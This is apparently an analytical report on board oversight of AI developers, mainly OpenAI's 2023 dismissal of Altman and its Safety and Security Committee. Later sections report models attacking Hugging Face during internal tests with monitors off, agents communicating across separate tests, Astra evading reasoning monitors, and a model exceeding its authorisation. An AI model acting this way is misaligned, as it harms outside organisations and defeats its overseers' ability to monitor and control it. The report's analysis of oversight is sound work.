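When it published the document, before these criticisms appeared, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. There is a fair argument for keeping the two documents separate. A company that could be fined for breaking any promise might promise less, so a voluntary document could preserve its more ambitious commitments. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework does not track, and in it OpenAI commits not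 to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels.

The critics are still right about the legal effect. If OpenAI kept developing a model that had reached a critical level, it could breach the Preparedness Framework without breaching the document that SB 53 obliges it to follow. The attorney general might still object if OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, but that would be a different case and probably a harder one. For outside directors, a breach of the voluntary Preparedness Framework looks more like a business decision than a violation of law, and Delaware's oversight duty is weakest for business decisions.

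The new framework also gives directors little control over its contents. OpenAI's legal staff run the process for updating it. OpenAI commits to presenting material updates "for oversight" to the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board and to the directors of the Irish subsidiary. The text does not require either body to approve a change or to see it before it takes effect.

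## OpenAI's outside directors dismiss the chief executive, November 2023

Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest step a board can take, and OpenAI's board is the only one at an AI developer to have taken it. On 17 November 2023, three non-executive directors and one executive director removed Sam Altman. By 21 November they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four soon left the board.

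### A board of six with no shareholders above it

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Three of its six directors were executives: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and chair of the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The non-executives were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

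A majority of the six-member board was four, so the non-executives needed an executive's vote to dismiss Altman, and Sutskever gave them his. The executives needed only one non-executive's vote to remove any of the others.

Nobody outside the board could overrule a majority of its directors. Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors were also the nonprofit's only legal members, and only they could elect or remove one another. Microsoft had committed up to $13 billion and owned 49% of the for-profit company, but had no vote on the board. OpenAI warned investors in writing that its mission came before profit and that they should view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Investors could not remove the directors, as shareholders of an ordinary UK company can.

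### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman was not on the call, and Microsoft had only a few minutes' warning. OpenAI (2023) said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had made it harder for the directors to do their job, but it did not mention any particular incident. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) mentions reports that three more people left, including the director of research.

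Microsoft said publicly that it remained committed to OpenAI, but privately pressed for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Thrive had been due to lead a purchase of shares from OpenAI's staff, who therefore had money at stake too. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

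On Sunday the board replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called the dismissal "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join it to lead a new AI research team.

On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Even Shear threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

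The board gave in on Tuesday 21 November and announced Altman's return the next day. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to appoint a board observer. Altman became a director again in March 2024, when the board also elected three new members.

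### What the directors say they were not told

Much of the evidence about the directors' reasons comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning its charitable mission. Several people involved in Altman's dismissal testified about it, although the case was not about whether the board had been right to dismiss him. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard Law*.

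According to the Daily Journal, Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. In Slashdot's account, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she first heard of it after an employee asked another director whether the board knew. She said she voted to remove Altman because of a pattern of behaviour, including a lack of honesty, resistance to oversight and "manipulation of board processes". Two of his senior managers had also complained to the board about how he ran the company.

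The charge of manipulation partly concerns Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, which was already discussing whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever has since testified that he found the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported asking her to leave.

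McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati's testimony partly supports this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive. Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to California Insider.

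If the directors' account is right, they had less information than BP's safety committee, which received a yearly report, though an incomplete one. They depended on the chief executive for information until two of his senior colleagues came to them with complaints. In March 2024 the new board set up an anonymous hotline for staff, which could reveal such complaints earlier.

### Was the board enforcing a safety commitment?

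The board's stated reason for dismissing Altman was his lack of candour, not product safety. The directors could not have been enforcing OpenAI's first safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, because the company did not publish it until December 2023.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's published summary, they found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances. They also found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024).

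The review is limited as evidence because the directors who replaced the old board commissioned it, and they published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the findings. But its main conclusion is consistent with Toner's account, which also describes a loss of trust.

Safety was part of that loss of trust. At the trial, Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released a model called GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Assuming the allegation was true, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* adds that the deployment of an earlier model, GPT-4, in India also concerned the board.

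The evidence on GPT-4 Turbo was weaker than it must have looked to the directors. Sutskever had told them about the matter in a memo. In sworn testimony in October 2025, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed one. He had thought he knew when he wrote the memo, but his information was second-hand.

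The dismissal is therefore good evidence of what happens when a board removes a chief executive it no longer trusts, but only indirect evidence about enforcing a particular promise. It is relevant to enforcement because directors cannot enforce a promise about testing if the chief executive misleads them about the tests. But a specific, documented breach would have given the board something to show Shear, the staff and Microsoft.

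### How the directors prepared

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The non-executives asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three non-executives, in a disappearing email, because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

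That fear was reasonable. The majority was the smallest possible, and Altman needed to win back only one of the four. But keeping the plan secret made it hard to check the evidence. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated her claims about why Altman and Brockman had left earlier jobs, but did not ask the people who could have confirmed them. He did not ask Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo either, although the memo described Kwon's opinion. Sutskever later testified that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

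The memo suggested people the board might want to speak to, but WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They gave important outsiders no advance notice and did not expect the dismissal to destabilise the company. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

The directors also chose Murati as interim chief executive. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman but did not support his removal once the company was at risk. The directors could have asked her beforehand whether she would defend their decision when speaking to staff. They had no inquiry to cite and a confidential source to protect, so they could say little publicly when employees demanded an explanation.

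WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. These findings are consistent because a board may lawfully dismiss a chief executive without being required to.

### Why staff and investors could reverse the decision

After Altman and Brockman left the board, three of the four remaining directors were non-executives, so the non-executives still had a majority when Sutskever changed his mind. They never lost a vote, but they gave in because the company they controlled was about to lose almost all its staff.

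Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign believable. If seven hundred people had needed to find jobs separately, leaving would have taken months, and many would have stayed. Microsoft could hire them together, under the same leaders, and already supplied OpenAI's computing power. The board legally controlled the company's assets and senior posts, but it could not make researchers stay.

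Employees had several reasons to sign the letter, and the number of signatures does not show which mattered most. Many owned a stake in the company and would have lost money if it had collapsed. Some were loyal to Altman or did not know what he was supposed to have done. Sutskever said he signed to save OpenAI from destruction (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). He also testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity, which he valued at about $7 billion in May 2026 (ABC7 News, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

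The three non-executives were fairly independent. They held no equity in OpenAI and so had no financial reason to protect its value. OpenAI's own test of independence was looser than the usual one. It depended on equity, so Altman passed it while running the company. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. The connection is distant, and nothing in Sutskever's answers suggests that it influenced her vote. The board's main weakness was that the three could not form a majority without Sutskever, who had shares, a job and close colleagues at OpenAI.

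On paper, outsiders also had almost no way to remove the directors, but the staff said they would leave unless the directors resigned. Altman set conditions too, which according to California Insider included the departure of the old board and a new one approved by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. Rosie Campbell, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. The board later created a Safety and Security Committee with the power to halt a release, a narrower step than dismissing a chief executive.

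### Ben & Jerry's and the risk of directors who answer to nobody

Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI's structure was the main problem. OpenAI raised money from people who wanted a profit, then let directors who chose their own successors decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission. Nobody can tie a bonus to benefiting humanity the way a company can tie one to profits, and the investors could not dismiss the directors, so nothing stopped the board from making a decision that hurt both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter think such directors may do too much, as well as too little, which is the usual worry.

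Their only earlier example is Ben & Jerry's, the American ice cream maker. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, the two agreed to keep a separate board of eleven directors. Nine chose their own colleagues and successors, and Unilever appointed the other two. The board oversaw the company's social mission and brand integrity, while Unilever chose the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

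The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. Then, in July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in what it called the Occupied Palestinian Territory and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. The independent directors had pushed for this over Unilever's objections. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a promise to stay in Israel under a different arrangement, and the board publicly disowned that promise.

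At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value within a short time, although it had also published disappointing results. In June 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names in Israel and the territories. This strengthened the licensee's right to make sales that the independent directors had wanted to stop.

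The directors sued Unilever, settled, and sued again in 2024. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new company imposed a nine-year term limit that forced out the board's chair and two other independent directors. The rest resigned rather than sign the company's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge these changes.

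Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly destroyed the value of the investors' holdings, and Altman stayed while most of the directors eventually left, as did several researchers known for their concern about safety, including Sutskever. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to people with money at stake would have let either crisis happen. They accept that the directors' motives are uncertain and do not claim that boards without this accountability always fail. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

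The argument is stronger on Ben & Jerry's than on OpenAI. The dismissal seriously alarmed OpenAI's investors but, judging by the company's 2026 valuation, caused them no lasting loss. Sutskever and Murati had both signed the letter asking for Altman's return, so it is hard to know whether the failed dismissal caused their later departures. The claim that the board damaged safety also assumes that it acted to protect safety, which WilmerHale's findings contradict. If the directors wanted a chief executive they could trust, they failed, but the harm to the mission is harder to measure.

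### Too much or too little?

Others draw nearly the opposite lesson, that such boards are too weak to resist financial pressure. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by polluting. Each small shareholder may dislike pollution but accepts the money, knowing that one vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to avoid a takeover therefore start polluting before a bidder appears. To prevent this, Hart and Zingales propose moving power from ordinary shareholders to the board or a controlling owner.

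*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this remedy is not enough for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power but still depended on "superstakeholders", people and companies that have a large interest in future profits and are hard to replace. Examples include scarce researchers paid partly in equity and technology companies that supply both money and computing power. Both groups helped to reverse Altman's dismissal. The law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied the idea of amoral drift to AI companies in a December 2023 article for the Harvard Business Review. He warned that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive".

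What happened at OpenAI is consistent with both arguments. The directors took a drastic step that investors could not veto, as Fried and Reiter would expect. Staff and investors then defeated them, as one would expect from the drift argument. Fried and Reiter themselves think OpenAI's present directors are more likely to favour profit over the mission in the short run.

The remedies are harder to reconcile. Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors remove such directors, as Anthropic's shareholders can by ending its trust. That would make another crisis less likely but give directors a reason not to challenge a profitable release. If the drift argument is right, a developer needs to reduce the pressure from staff and partners instead, for example by paying researchers less in equity or buying computing power from several suppliers. Either would be expensive for a company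 competing for researchers and computing power.

Few cases bear on the disagreement. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with directors of this kind, and the third, Anthropic, has had no comparable crisis. They exclude foundation-controlled companies such as the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk, because those foundations need the profits to pay for their own work. Two public failures show that the danger is real, but not how often it occurs or whether conventional boards would do better.

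Successes are also easier to miss. In 2008 the chief executive of Ben & Jerry's proposed closing a factory in Vermont. According to the independent directors, Unilever dropped the plan after they objected. There was no public fight, and the episode became known through a later lawsuit. Similar cases at AI developers could also go unnoticed.

It is unclear from the OpenAI case how much of the outcome was due to the board's structure and how much to poor preparation. Directors with the same powers might have kept the staff's support if they had hired an outside investigator, found a successor willing to defend the decision and published specific reasons. They might still have lost, since Microsoft could have made the same offer. No AI developer's board has yet tried to dismiss a chief executive with this preparation.

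## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

Six months after OpenAI's directors failed to remove Sam Altman, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee with a narrower task. The committee initially had little independence from Altman and no power to hold back a model. It can now hold back a single model without dismissing anyone, so its members need less support from staff and investors than the directors did in 2023.

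### From Altman's committee to an independent one

OpenAI (2024) announced the committee on 28 May 2024. Its first members were four directors and five employees. The directors were Altman, Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The employees included the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment research. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined in June. Six of the ten members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first job was a 90-day review of safety processes that several of its members ran.

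After the review, in September 2024, Altman and the employees left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release. The committee, together with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. It would also approve a new safety framework for launches.

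OpenAI's committee hears about a model early enough to stop its release, whereas BP's safety committee only monitored managers. OpenAI's committee gets this information largely from the managers who want to release the model, but the company also promised it regular contact with safety and security staff, who could give it a second view.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, could have objected. In October they agreed not to, in return for commitments from OpenAI. The terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) closely match those in the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025).

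Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But they made those powers harder to take away. OpenAI must notify the California attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority. A San Francisco court settles disputes under the memorandum, which neither side can end alone. In the UK, by contrast, only the company can normally enforce a director's general duties.

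On safety and security issues, directors of OpenAI's for-profit company may consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. By contrast, a UK non-executive who wants to delay a release has to believe that the delay will benefit shareholders in the end, unless the company's articles set another purpose. OpenAI's rule is also stricter than a public benefit corporation's usual duty to balance profit against purpose. Directors could still disagree about what the mission requires, since one could sincerely believe that a quick release serves humanity by keeping a less careful rival from taking the lead. Not For Private Gain notes that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

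A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can also require safeguards, up to halting a release, even if the model passes the thresholds in OpenAI's own framework. When a decision needs approval, managers must wait until the committee agrees, but when the committee can only call a halt, it has to discover the problem in time. The contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions need approval.

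A UK non-executive who wanted to stop a release would usually need a majority of the whole board. The board could delegate the decision to a committee of non-executives, but could take it back at its next meeting without telling any public official.

Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. He may observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. Unlike a UK non-executive, he has no vote at those meetings. He also doesn't share a non-executive's legal responsibility for the company's success, so he can judge a release without having to answer for the company's revenue. However, his right to information covers only what managers tell the board, which weakens his position.

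The company's board must have a majority of independent directors, who cannot be employees or managers. The board decides whether any of them has a relationship that could compromise their judgement. Boards under the UK Code also make that decision, but they have to check each director against the Code's list of suspect ties and explain any exception. The California memorandum has no such list and does not require an explanation.

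Within a year of the restructuring, at least one director besides Kolter had to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Without this rule, Kolter could have been the only director on that board with no duties to the company it controls. A UK unitary board has no equivalent rule, because its directors all serve the same company.

The agreements give committee members less protection from removal than the list of powers might suggest. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, so investors cannot vote in their own, although Not For Private Gain pointed out in November 2025 that the nonprofit's right to dismiss directors is not exclusive. The agreements also do not prevent the nonprofit's other directors from replacing Kolter as chair or changing the committee's members. Kolter therefore has to worry about removal by his fellow nonprofit directors, most of whom also sit on the company's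 board, whereas a UK non-executive mainly has to worry about shareholders.

### The delays Kolter described

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. The campaigner Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values there (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). A few days later Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

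Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay". In many other cases, he said, the committee had asked questions or wanted more data before its final review, which also delayed the model. He said nobody had pushed back.

This sworn testimony is the best evidence so far that non-executives at an AI developer have slowed releases, and it at least partly answers Weissman's complaint. But Kolter's published remarks do not specify which models were delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed as a result. A delay could therefore mean a two-day wait for a missing document or a two-month wait for a safeguard.

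Kolter also spoke of requesting delays, although the agreements allow the committee to require them. Since managers agreed to both requests, nobody has tested what would happen if a chief executive refused. The informal delays may have done more good than the formal ones. OpenAI's managers know that the committee will ask for missing data, so they have a reason to collect it before the meeting.

### The release of Astra

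The most important release decision since the agreements concerned GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is the top level in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

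OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the critical level and said OpenAI judged the safeguards good enough for release. In tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra's written reasoning, which the company monitors for signs of misconduct, had become less revealing, and that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

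Neither document mentions the committee. If the approval right works as the California memorandum describes, Kolter and his colleagues must have accepted the release, and they may have shaped it. But the public record includes only OpenAI's reasons, not theirs, so outsiders cannot tell whether they asked for more time or what they thought of the weaker monitoring.

The committee also had an obvious condition to set, which was that OpenAI update its Preparedness Framework first. OpenAI was supposed to do this before any model reached the critical level, because the existing version, last updated in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for such models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a rewrite was under way on 18 August. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards instead of meeting a standard it had set in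 advance. OpenAI could reply that it delayed the model while it built and tested those safeguards, and that this matters more than when it updated the document. Still, a non-executive can check a release against a written standard much more easily than they can judge managers' assurance that the new safeguards are sufficient.

In late September, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes a company statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI described the decision as its own. Managers may have been more willing to make it because they expected the committee to object, but that is a guess.

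### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The delays Kolter described all concerned releases, but the most serious known incident at OpenAI happened during internal testing, when its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Not For Private Gain reconstructed what staff knew beforehand, largely from OpenAI's technical report and its researchers' public statements.

| 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
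|---|---|---|
| May | AI agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating | Did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Suspicious activity came from a cybersecurity test | Advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents had crashed an internal server | Repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| After 16 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack and reported it to law enforcement | Traced the attack to OpenAI's models and disclosed this on 21 July |

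OpenAI's staff decided to continue at least twice, on 27 June and 7 July. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about either decision, or about the earlier signs of trouble. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. Both agreements cover the development of models as well as their release, so the committee was entitled to review how OpenAI ran these tests. But that right helps only if somebody reports that a test has gone wrong. Even the quarterly summary of staff safety reports that California's SB 53 requires could have arrived too late, since the public disclosure came less than four weeks after the 27 June decision.

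The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to Altman on 3 August that OpenAI had not known about the attack until Hugging Face detected and reported it. They cited press reports of disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and of employees who sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. They told OpenAI to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests of this kind until it could show that it controlled them. California's attorney general, who is responsible for enforcing an agreement with OpenAI, has also opened an investigation, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a highly critical review published a year after the restructuring.

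In its defence, OpenAI says the safeguards it then used on released products would have prevented the attack. It paused some training for two weeks, then allowed smaller projects to resume under stricter controls, and did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. Not For Private Gain acknowledges that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But OpenAI has admitted that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. A committee member could have asked beforehand which safeguards applied to internal tests and who could switch them off, even without understanding the attack.

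The directors can no longer say they were unaware of that risk. Under Delaware's oversight duty, directors are not liable for warnings that never reached them, but if staff again ran a dangerous test without monitors, the board would have to explain why it had not insisted on being told.

### Part-time members and conflicting interests

The committee's members are part-time, so it would need staff to check such things for itself. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. In November 2025, Encode's Nathan Calvin, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, had told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

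Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, and it makes sense to keep most researchers in the company that builds the models. But the nonprofit's committee is supposed to check that company's work, and checking also takes time and expertise.

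Under the California memorandum, the company must provide, free of charge, the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. So if the committee lacks staff, the nonprofit's directors have either not asked for them or not insisted. A UK non-executive can take outside advice at the company's expense, but has no comparable right to settle a dispute over staffing.

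For now the committee depends on the company's own safety teams, which have been through considerable upheaval. The head of safety systems announced his departure days before the Hugging Face attack. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the team has changed, the committee needs to know who now prepares its briefings and whether that person is also responsible for the launch date.

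Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. They must put the mission first on safety in both roles, and the memorandum requires yearly training on their duties to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer helps to provide. However, they also have to approve the company's budgets and prepare it for a possible share listing. If they vote for an ambitious launch schedule as company directors, they are unlikely to be its toughest critics as nonprofit directors.

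Some directors also have business ties to OpenAI. David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial services company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Both companies are OpenAI customers featured on its website. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company and OpenAI business partner. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that D'Angelo, a member of the safety committee from the start, holds shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreements.

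None of this proves that a director has put money before safety. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, presented Vélez and Vince as experienced leaders of global institutions. The head of a bank also has good reason to want secure AI models, and D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023. Altman is the only manager on the company's board, so OpenAI can meet its promise of an independent majority if independence mainly means not working there. The UK Code would require a board to consider whether each business relationship was material and, if so, to explain why it still called the director independent. OpenAI has not published the standard it applies or said which of its directors meet it.

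### Paul Christiano joins

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI announced Paul Christiano as a director of its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems aligned with human interests, and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to the Foundation, he is also a member of the safety committee but only a non-voting observer at the company, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards. His appointment met the deadline for a second nonprofit-only director with about six weeks to spare.

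Christiano (2026) explained his decision the same day in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He believes AI could soon automate AI research and that progress might then accelerate very quickly. Developers train their models to earn as much reward as possible, which he fears could lead a model to undermine human control and hide what it is doing. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stresses that these estimates are subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

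BP's safety committee had only a non-voting expert adviser. OpenAI's now has two voting members, Kolter and Christiano, who can read a technical test report critically and so are unlikely to accept general assurances. Neither sits on the company's board, but if the other three members are the same as in 2025, company directors still hold a majority on the committee.

*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that Christiano's appointment, which came weeks after the Hugging Face attack, was partly public relations. Public relations may have influenced the timing, but that does not make his vote count for less. He wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does badly by that standard, because most of what outsiders know about its decisions comes from one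 afternoon of testimony that Kolter gave in a lawsuit to which he was not a party.

### Three dismissed researchers write to the committee

About a month later, the committee received a complaint about how OpenAI treats the people the committee relies on for information. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote to the committee and two other advisory groups a week after the company dismissed them. Their *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* argues that the abrupt dismissals have left colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts.

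Directors on the committee who want to hear about a problem from someone other than senior management need to hear from people in jobs like theirs. Korbak investigated why Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and was the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases. Balesni tested models for misalignment and says he discussed his work on monitoring with board members.

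The letter presents OpenAI's side only through the accusations that the three answer. These seem to have concerned a leak to the technology news site The Information, contacts with outside organisations, and access to an executive's email. The three deny the leak. Korbak and Balesni say they shared information as their jobs required, while the company was still working out its policies. Wang says she had permission to use the executive's account for recruiting and had asked for the access to end. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes. The three also mention rumours about a memo to the board, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

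The letter from the three cannot establish whether the dismissals were fair, because a company has to protect confidential material and OpenAI may have had evidence that the letter does not mention. Without settling that question, the committee could ask whether staff now know what they may tell directors and outside evaluators, and whether fewer of them are raising concerns. At a UK bank, a non-executive is normally answerable for the whistleblowing system, but neither of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general gives a committee member that responsibility.

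The three asked OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, to set clear rules for working with outsiders, and to honour Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They feared that OpenAI might use their dismissals as an excuse to drop that promise.

### Outside assessors and the first annual report

On 16 November OpenAI went ahead with a version of the promise, naming four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each has an agreed scope and a secure place to work on site, and must disclose conflicts of interest. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*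 (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

Even limited access could help the committee, which otherwise learns about the models mainly from people who work for Altman. The benefit depends on whether assessors can take a serious concern straight to Kolter, which would give the committee a source that managers do not control. If managers summarise the findings first, OpenAI could repeat what happened at BP, where head office condensed the refineries' safety reports before the directors saw them. The scope matters too, because an assessor who examines only finished models would probably miss a failure like the one in July.

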